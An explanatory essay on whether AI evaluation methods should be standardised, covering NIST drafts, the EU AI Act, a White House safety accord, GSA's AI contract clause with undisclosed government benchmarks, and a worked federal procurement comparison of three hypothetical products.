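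Official tests can be much harder to replace, and Europe's laboratory test of cars' fuel consumption is a better warning of this than the keyboard. Regulators last revised it in 1997 and began to replace it only in 2017. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9 per cent in 2001 to 42 per cent in 2015, as manufacturers learned to exploit the test. By then, emission limits and many countries' car taxes depended on the old figures. Lock-in is therefore a good reason to keep a particular AI test out of laws and long contracts, but a weak reason to avoid recommending one.

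### What the history of the thermometer suggests

People who want standards sooner can argue that a science matures by using imperfect ones. Weidinger and colleagues mention early thermometers as an example, and the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells the story at length in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

To choose the best fluid for a thermometer, scientists in the 18th century had to know how evenly each fluid expands as it gets hotter, but to measure that they needed a thermometer they could trust. The choice mattered because when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer that agreed with it at the freezing and boiling points of water read about 44.

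Even the boiling point was unreliable, because water in a clean, smooth vessel can get several degrees above its normal boiling point before it boils. In 1777 a Royal Society committee under Henry Cavendish recommended that instrument makers mark the boiling point with the thermometer in the steam rather than the water. Steam gave steadier readings, although nobody could fully explain why.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely under varied conditions, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a theoretical definition of temperature around the same time, and scientists eventually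 used it to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People adopt a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to learn more, and then use what they learned to replace it.

A provisional AI test could help in the same way. If three laboratories run the same test on Alder and get different scores, they know that something in the procedure is too loose and can look for it. Their scores would also differ if each ran a different test, but nobody would learn much from that.

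The comparison with thermometers has limits. AI developers benefit from higher scores, so an AI test, unlike a thermometer, may get less accurate the more people use it. "Safety" is also probably not a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be. Regnault's check would not have caught a test that consistently measured the wrong thing. Instrument makers could also abandon a poor thermometer without a legislature's approval, which might be needed to abandon an AI test written into law.

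A provisional standard should therefore have a version number, as the international network recommends for evaluation code, and an expiry date that applies unless someone renews it. Buyers will need a way to convert old scores when the test changes. Someone also has to check whether the standard works. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, AI standards often lack clear measures of success. NIST proposes judging them with a "theory of change", an account of how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits. NIST counts promoting innovation and competition among those benefits, so this approach could eventually provide some of the missing evidence on whether common methods help new suppliers.

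### What waiting costs

Without a standard, buyers look at whichever test results sellers choose to show them. Alder's vendor can truthfully advertise the three benchmarks on which Alder leads, and Birch's vendor can do the same with three others.

Whether a provisional test is worth adopting can depend on how long agencies keep using it after a better one is ready. As a rough illustration, suppose the provisional test would save agencies $2 million a year in bad purchases, compared with relying on sellers' own results, and a much better test will be ready in three years. Using the provisional test until then would save $6 million. Suppose there is also an even chance that agencies will keep using it for four years too long, at a cost of $3 million a year. The expected loss is 0.5 × 4 × 3 = $6 million, which cancels the saving. If an expiry date limited the delay to one year, the expected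 loss would be only $1.5 million, leaving an expected net saving of $4.5 million.

But if a common test misleads buyers more than the sellers' own results do, the annual saving becomes a loss, and setting an expiry date does not change that. Some safety benchmarks may be this bad, since tests with the same label can rank the same chatbots in very different orders. An agency that tries the finalists on its own cases, rather than relying on sellers' results, also has less to gain from a common test.

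Waiting to standardise can also harm people who neither buy nor sell AI. When NIST published draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026, 18 civil society organisations replied jointly in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Their main concern, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, was that the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They asked for explicit civil rights requirements and for benchmarks specific to fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice. Without such tests, an agency could buy software with a high average score and not notice that it often fails one group of claimants.

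But it is also hard to write a good test in these areas. BBQ, the most widely reported test of bias, may mostly measure reasoning, so making it compulsory could give agencies false confidence. For now there is a better case for requiring vendors to report error rates separately for each group. An agency can ask for that without deciding which bias benchmark is best.

### What standards bodies have settled so far

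The guidance that the civil society groups wanted to strengthen, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers benchmarks that a computer can score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, describes three sections and a glossary. The sections deal with choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, so the document touches each of the four lower levels. NIST asked readers which practices were already established and which were only emerging, which suggests it was unsure how much of the document the field would accept. The comment period ended on 31 March. In July the international network's guide still cited the January draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

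The network's guide builds on that draft and adds detail on some points, such as the distinction between scoring and prompting. Evaluators should always score models the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know. An office comparing Alder and Birch for staff who will type plain questions should use plain questions for both. An evaluator who wants to know the most each model can do should find the best prompt for each.

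However, the guide covers only existing automated tests. It doesn't explain how to design a new test or interpret the results, so a benefits office could follow every step and still not know whether a score of 85 per cent was good enough. It also excludes red teaming, agents and tests of how a model tends to behave.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced the guide, lists companion papers by individual members. A French paper on working with a small budget advises evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next. Its members may not always agree so easily. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called an earlier agreement "preliminary"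 and promised that NIST's AI centre would keep advocating for American interests.

NIST has released several other drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one, NIST AI 200-2, as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. NIST invited comments from procurement specialists, among others. The method might give each agency a test that suits its work, but vendors would have to prove themselves to each agency separately.

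NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is now the US government's term for AI. An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. Researchers often use such studies to test whether a model would help an amateur do something dangerous. A standard method would make the results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

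In a bulletin on its security work, NIST (2026) also announced draft definitions for attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It hopes that a common language will inform later standards and guides for assessing security. Defining terms first is sensible, because evaluators would struggle to agree on how to test for an attack without a shared name for it.

International standards are moving more slowly. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work on AI through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. In 2022 they published a technical specification for measuring how well machine-learning systems sort things into categories. That task has clear right answers, so it is easier to standardise than AI testing in general.

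NIST hopes to speed up the work by writing "zero drafts", which it gives to an American committee to propose to SC 42. After that, NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. Its outline on testing defines "evaluation" as finding out how far something meets a set of criteria, and "testing" as one way of doing this that follows a strict and repeatable procedure. By these definitions, an interview with caseworkers can be part of an evaluation but is not a test. The international network uses "evaluation" more narrowly, so even NIST and a network it belongs to do not fully agree on the vocabulary.

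Vendors have supported this approach. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers support, welcomed the outline in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), and the Chamber's Richards praised the process. Neither response is surprising, since the outline would not bind a vendor to any particular test.

By the end of July 2026, NIST had published a full draft on documenting models and data, but the standard on testing was still an outline more than ten months after comments on it had closed. This fits the view that reporting is easier to standardise than testing, though two documents are not much evidence. Reporting is also disputed. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), NIST asked which parts of its templates should be compulsory and how they should describe tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported that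 members of the international network could not agree on how flexible such templates should be.

The European Union's AI Act shows the risk of making a law depend on standards that do not yet exist. Under the Act, a company that follows the official European standards can presume that its high-risk system meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards, on subjects including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

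The delay weakens the assumption that waiting does little harm, because the people the law was meant to protect have to wait too. But even if the committees had hurried, they would not have known how accurate a benefits system needs to be, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no number. The EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to the international network's guide, so a developer has to defend its choice of test.

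Public bodies are developing particular tests without making them compulsory. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, which Scale AI produced with NIST's AI centre (now called CAISSI) to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. DualChem and AITE, NIST's programme of tests on secret data, give agencies tests to try before anyone has to choose an official one.

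| Document or test | Level | Stage in early December 2026 | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST definitions of attacks | Vocabulary | Open for comment until 18 December | How to assess security |
| NIST documentation templates | Reporting | Comments closed in September | How rigid the templates should be |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Vocabulary, reporting, procedure and statistics | Apparently still a draft | Which practices the field already accepts |
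| International network's guide | Procedure, with a glossary | Published in July | What small evaluators should do first, and whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Procedure | Comments closed in October | How to compare results from different custom tests |
| NIST uplift draft | Procedure | Open for comment until 22 February 2027 | How much uplift is too much |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics | Published | When its extra assumptions are reasonable |
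| ISO/IEC standard on testing, as proposed by NIST | Vocabulary and a general framework | Still an outline in July | Which methods to use |
| European standards under the AI Act | Mostly procedure | Missed the original deadline | What accuracy is "appropriate" |
| DualChem | Particular test | Published in October | Whether others will adopt it |

None of these documents sets a pass mark for AI systems in general. The bodies that write them have mostly acted as though it is too early to standardise tests and pass marks, but not too early to standardise the lower levels.

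### Standards set by date

The White House has taken a different approach and set dates first. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary AI safety accord with four commitments and no deadlines. In December they agreed to voluntary deadlines, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

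A control, unlike a test, is something a company does to prevent or limit harm, such as restricting who can copy a model or requiring two people to approve a release. An auditor can check from records whether the company did these things, without measuring what the model can do. Auditors have decades of experience with such checks in finance and computer security, so the state of AI evaluation is less of an obstacle to an early deadline for controls.

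The two overlap when the control is itself a test. Suppose a company promises to test every model for hacking ability before release. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests, but whether a low score means the model is safe depends on the test's validity. The company could pass the audit with a test that can't detect the danger. The deadlines therefore do not show that AI evaluation is ready for standard tests.

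The accord also leaves much of the auditing undefined. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who may carry out the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might review controls it had helped design. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves these points open. She also warns that smaller developers could not take part if assessments became too expensive.

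The companies could settle these questions of vocabulary, reporting and procedure without waiting for a better science of evaluation. They could agree on what "independent" means and publish the scope of each audit. Currently, a company can meet the December deadline for outside auditing by signing a contract with an auditor, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish the work.

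## How the two claims meet in government purchasing

Federal agencies are already buying AI and cannot wait for auditors or standards committees to finish their work. In each purchase, an agency must decide how much to tell vendors about its tests and how much to ask them about theirs.

### What a solicitation must disclose

When an agency asks for competing proposals, federal law requires it to list the significant factors it will use to choose among them, including price, and state their relative importance. It must then choose on those factors alone. If the benefits office announced that it would consider accuracy, data protection and price, with accuracy counting most, it could not then turn down a product because of its tone.

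The agency does not have to disclose its rating method, which is how its staff turn findings into a grade for each offer. It might decide privately that 90 per cent accuracy is "outstanding" and 80 per cent "acceptable". The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, long expressly allowed agencies to withhold the method. In 2025 the government began to replace the FAR with a shorter text, which agencies adopted through "deviations" ahead of formal rulemaking. The health department (HHS), for example, approved one for negotiated purchases and several other subjects on 21 November 2025, according to its *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2* (2026). A deviation cannot change a statute, so agencies must still disclose the factors. They can still withhold the rating method, because the statute does not require them to disclose it.

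A rating method is part of evaluating bids and is different from an AI evaluation method. If an office requires every product to score at least 80 per cent on a benchmark, it must tell bidders. It is less clear how much the office must explain about the benchmark itself, because Congress wrote these rules long before agencies could test competing chatbots. An office that names "accuracy on eligibility questions" as a factor has probably done enough, even if it does not reveal its prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring rule. Bidders can therefore count on seeing the criteria but not the evaluation method.

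A losing bidder can usually ask for a debriefing, in which the agency explains the weaknesses it found in the bid, the overall ratings and the reasons for its choice. The agency does not provide a point-by-point comparison with the winning bid. If the bidder thinks the agency used a factor it had not stated, it can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Lighter rules apply to many orders placed under shared contracts.

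### What OMB tells agencies to request

OMB issued two memoranda in 2025 that affect what agencies ask of AI vendors. The first, M-25-22, covers AI purchasing in general, and both sides of the argument about testing can find support in it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction that agencies communicate "clear and specific requirements". The Business Software Alliance cites its advice to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate. OMB also encouraged agencies to test products before choosing one, but did not prescribe a common test.

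The second memorandum, M-26-04, implements a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the language models the government buys. The order set out two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB told agencies to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy, a model or system card (a developer's description of its model), guidance for users and a way to report bad output. For some purchases, agencies can ask for more, including how the developer evaluated the model. The order advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data.

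Developers often leave prompts and settings out of what they publish, so an agency could collect all the basic documents and still be unable to repeat a single test. To compare products, it would also have to ask for those details.

Under the same order, a vendor must pay to decommission its model if the agency ends the contract because the model breached the principles and the vendor did not fix it within a reasonable period. Failing a neutrality test could therefore be expensive, which is partly why vendors cared so much about GSA's testing plans.

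### GSA's first draft

In March 2026 GSA proposed clause 552.239-7001 for its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of shared contracts for commercial products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government test a contractor's AI system at any time "using its own benchmarks". It could check for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The contractor would have to provide tools to run the tests automatically. The government could share the results to help the contractor fix problems, but would have "no obligation" to disclose the data or methods behind them.

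The government has good reason to keep testing models after it signs a contract, because vendors keep changing them. A score from January may not apply to the version that caseworkers use in June. GSA's draft also asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

It is harder to see why GSA needed to keep the whole method secret. Secret test items help prevent contamination, but the draft also guarded against it by classing the government's benchmarks as government data, which contractors could not use to train models for other customers. That rule would have been difficult to enforce, but together with secret items it might have let GSA explain its scoring without revealing the answers.

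GSA required contractors to provide, on request and under confidentiality protections, existing documentation on matters including how they tested for breaches of the unbiased AI principles. The government could suspend a system until the contractor had dealt with any problems. If the government ended the contract because of a breach, the contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs. GSA set no limit on those costs. It also gave the contractor no period to fix the problem, although the president's order had called for one.

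The law on solicitations helps little with such a clause, because it governs how an agency chooses a winner. A company could win a contract on published factors and later lose it over a test whose method it had never seen.

### The June revision

GSA published a new draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes. The new clause would cover only large language models that process government data, with some exceptions. A contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it had received specific written notice of a breach and failed to correct it. The government would have to give the contractor enough information, in confidence, to understand the finding and take reasonable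 steps to fix the problem. Contractors would not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets.

GSA kept the right to use its own undisclosed benchmarks. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the government would have to explain them only after acting against a contractor. That explanation would help a company trying to keep its contract, but not a start-up deciding whether its model was good enough to bid. The claim that publishing evaluation methods promotes competition depends on such start-ups.

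The draft still asked for contractors' testing methods. A contractor that considered its method a trade secret could probably have refused to disclose it, so the government might have learned the least about the most original tests.

### The clause now in force

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a deviation from its own purchasing regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause would take effect on 19 October, but that contracting officers could use it immediately and could add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, will follow, but GSA has not announced a date.

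*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) noted that industry groups had requested some of the changes. GSA removed most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. GSA also capped decommissioning costs at 25 per cent of the affected order.

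The government can still run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension until the contractor resolved the problem. Will's account of the changes does not mention the duty to explain an adverse finding, which was the main concession on secrecy in June.

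The move to "reasonable efforts" may make vendors more willing to show the government their own tests. If a contractor only has to make a reasonable effort, one bad score does not prove a breach, and the contractor's best defence is a record of how it tested the model and what it fixed. But this defence mainly protects the contractor from termination and costs, because the government can still suspend the model.

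The cap also makes it possible to estimate how much an undisclosed test might discourage bidders. On a $2 million order, a contractor could owe at most $500,000 for decommissioning. Suppose a small vendor expects a 10 per cent chance of failing a disclosed test and a 20 per cent chance of failing a secret one. If failure always meant paying the maximum, the vendor would add $50,000 to its price for the disclosed test and $100,000 for the secret one. Secrecy would therefore raise its price by $50,000, or 2.5 per cent of the order. That increase could lose the vendor a close competition but probably would not stop it from bidding. It may worry more about losing the rest of the contract, or about a public finding that its model is biased.

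### What the sellers objected to

Testing was a small part of the dispute. Most comments were about who owns data, which foreign components contractors may use and how far contractors are responsible for their suppliers. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles.

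TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), on the March draft, complained that vendors might have to fix problems or dispute test results without clearly understanding the standards behind them. It also opposed requiring vendors to disclose how they test for neutrality or performance, because many treat their methods as "highly sensitive intellectual property". It warned that the clause would be especially likely to deter new AI companies because they are least able to depart from their standard commercial terms, and it did not single out the secret tests as the cause.

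The Chamber of Commerce had less to say about testing. Richards listed "broad audit rights based on undisclosed Government benchmarks" among requirements that went well beyond commercial norms. He warned that such requirements might be technically impossible for many providers to meet and so reduce the number of vendors. He wanted the whole clause to follow commercial practice more closely, but did not ask GSA to publish its benchmarks.

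The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, responded to the June draft by asking GSA to drop its own benchmarks and have vendors use "objective commercial or widely accepted benchmarks" to show that they followed the principles. If the government did run tests, the Alliance wanted advance notice and a limit on how often they were run. It also asked how contractors could build testing tools without knowing what the tests were. An ordinary programming interface would be enough for a set of questions and answers, but testing an agent might require more.

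None of these three organisations identified a company that had decided not to bid because of the secret tests, so their comments are evidence of what sellers fear rather than of any actual effect on bidding.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents firms that sell commercial products and services to the government. In its comments on the June draft, it asked GSA to replace "neutral, nonpartisan" with objective, testable criteria or to refer to an established evaluation framework, but it did not name a framework. It also did not mention the government's undisclosed benchmarks.

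The Coalition also raised a practical problem with asking contractors for their testing methods. Most contractors use or adapt another company's model, and the developer does not show them how it tested that model. They can describe only their own prompts and the checks they ran on their finished product. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the major developers itself and publish a list of accepted companies. This would spare small contractors a negotiation they cannot win, and GSA could obtain each developer's methods once. However, the list could put new developers who are not yet on it at a disadvantage.

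These comments concern what contractors should know. A family that wrongly loses its benefits also has an interest in knowing how the office tested its software, and a confidential briefing for vendors would not help the family. The civil society groups that commented on NIST's draft guidance wanted tests for discrimination in particular fields, but the comments on GSA's clause hardly addressed such tests. By Londoño's reasoning about the White House's secret framework, GSA could hide questions that would be harmful to release, but would have no good reason to hide what it means by "ideological content".

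### Whether the sellers' positions are consistent

A seller might want the government to publish its own tests, vendors' tests to stay confidential and no particular test to become the standard. None of these organisations asked for exactly this combination in its comments on the clause. TechNet took the first two positions, at least in effect. The Chamber advised against standardising a specific assessment in its 2024 letter, and in 2026 it objected to undisclosed government benchmarks.

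The three positions are compatible, and one can reasonably defend holding them all. A government can suspend a product, end a contract and charge the vendor for the consequences. People generally expect to know the rules before anyone uses that power against them. A vendor that advertises a score has no such power over the agency, which can ignore the score. The vendor also paid to develop its tests, and rivals could copy them if it published them. On the third position, if the science is unsettled, each agency should choose a test that suits its purchase and replace it when a better one appears. Vendors can cope with different tests as long as they can read them in advance.

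This works if the agency can produce a good test of its own. Suppose the benefits office cannot, each bidder sends a score from a different test without details of the method, and no standard test exists. The office then has no sound way to compare how well the products work. Together, the sellers' positions would leave the agencies with the least expertise worst off.

The defence is also weaker for confidential vendor tests than for the other two positions. GSA had asked contractors to show their methods to the government, not to publish them, and its March draft barred the government from disclosing confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. Rivals are much less likely to copy a method that only the buyer sees. TechNet had a fair point that the confidentiality protections should be clearer, especially for an original red-teaming technique. But that concern hardly justifies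 withholding the prompt and the number of attempts used to produce a score that the vendor advertises. The buyer needs those details even more if there is no standard test.

The government's position in March had a similar weakness. It had good reason to want to see vendors' methods, which it needed to judge their claims, but it did not accept that vendors had good reason to want to see its methods to judge its findings.

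The Business Software Alliance's proposal would give agencies something to compare, but it assumes that good, widely accepted tests of truthfulness and neutrality already exist, which conflicts with the claim that it is too early to standardise evaluation methods. Existing bias benchmarks can rank the same models very differently, so a vendor free to choose among them could pick the one on which it did best. If GSA chose one for all vendors, it would be setting a standard test when the evidence for any particular choice is poor.

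### One purchase under four rules

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third product, Cedar, compete for the benefits office's contract at the same price. A large company makes Alder, and a start-up makes Cedar. On fresh questions of the kind that caseworkers ask, Alder would get 78 per cent right, Birch 80 and Cedar 84, but the office does not know this. It could compare them in four ways:

1. Each vendor chooses its own test. Alder's vendor reports 91 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, Birch's reports 88 on a test of reading official forms, and Cedar's reports 86 on benefits questions that it wrote itself.
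2. The office publishes a common test, including the questions and answers. Alder's vendor can afford the most tuning and gains nine points. Birch gains four and Cedar one.
3. The office publishes the method and 200 practice questions, but holds back the 800 questions that count. Vendors can still tune their products to the method, which adds two points for Alder, one for Birch and none for Cedar.
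4. The office runs a trial on its own work. Caseworkers use each product on 1,000 difficult past cases, and experts check the caseworkers' final decisions. Birch shows its arithmetic, so staff catch many of its mistakes. Cedar gives only an answer, and staff sometimes misapply it.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-chosen tests | 91 | 88 | 86 | Alder, if the office goes by the highest number |
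| Published common test | 87 | 84 | 85 | Alder |
| Common method, held-out items | 80 | 81 | 84 | Cedar |
| Trial on the office's own work | 80 | 86 | 82 | Birch |

The scores are invented, and other scores would produce other winners. But whatever the scores, the first rule measures how well vendors choose tests, the second measures a mix of accuracy and preparation, the third measures something close to accuracy alone, and the fourth measures how well caseworkers do with the product.

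Cedar's three-point lead over Birch under the third rule is unlikely to be luck. If exactly one of the two products is right on 10 per cent of the questions, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.10 − 0.03²) / 800) = 0.011,

or 1.1 points, so the lead is about 2.7 standard errors. With only 200 held-out questions, it would have been 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

In the trial, Birch leads Cedar by four points. If the office assigned the cases at random and they are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The true interval is probably wider, because each caseworker handles many cases and has particular habits.

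The trial matters most to a large office. If caseworkers handle 10,000 such cases a year, they would make 2,000 mistakes with Alder, 1,800 with Cedar and 1,400 with Birch. Holding back the questions instead of publishing them therefore prevents 200 mistakes a year, and the trial prevents another 400. If each trial case takes half an hour, the trial takes 1,500 hours of caseworkers' time, or just under four hours for each mistake it prevents in the first year. In an office with only 200 such cases a year, the trial would prevent eight mistakes in the first year, and each would take nearly 190 hours to prevent.

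To save time, the office might try only two finalists. If it chose them using the published test, it would try Alder and Cedar and never discover that Birch was best. If it used the held-out questions, it would try Cedar and Birch and choose Birch. Vendor-chosen tests would also put Birch in the final two, but only because its vendor had picked a flattering test.

The start-up has the strongest reason to bid under the third rule, because it can run the practice questions and see that it has a good chance, and its larger rival cannot memorise the real ones. If the office had kept the method secret too, the start-up might have done just as well on the test, but it would have had to decide whether to bid without knowing its chances. This supports publishing the method, at least in a market where newcomers have good products but lack a reputation. If the office published the real questions as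 well, Alder would win the contract.

The office also avoids adopting a standard. It can use the third rule to choose a shortlist and the fourth to choose a winner, without claiming that any other agency should use its questions. In the solicitation, it would list accuracy on eligibility questions and trial performance as factors and state their relative importance. It could legally keep the test questions secret while publishing far more of the method than the law requires.

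### Who would write and run the test

The office would need people who know benefits law, people who can design a test and people who can run the software. If an expert takes half an hour to write and check each question, 1,000 questions take 500 hours. Few small agencies could do this for every purchase. GAO found in 2026 that limited technical expertise was a problem for agencies that buy AI. Agencies with this problem are the most likely to depend on vendors' own scores.

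The partnership that GSA and NIST's AI centre announced in March 2026 could divide this work between the centre and the agencies. It involves USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try models from several companies. The centre could develop a method once, covering the prompts, the number of attempts, the scoring and the statistics, and each agency could add held-out questions from its own work. Vendors would then have one method to learn, even though the questions differed. Agencies would still need their own trials to find out how staff use a product, but they could limit those to the finalists.

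A shared platform has risks too. If every agency relied on the same benchmark scores from USAi, those scores would become a standard in practice, even if no one had shown that they predict how well a model performs at agency work. A start-up whose model was not on the platform might also find it harder to win a contract than it does now. GSA could reduce both risks by publishing how a company gets its model onto USAi and telling agencies which uses each test has been validated for.
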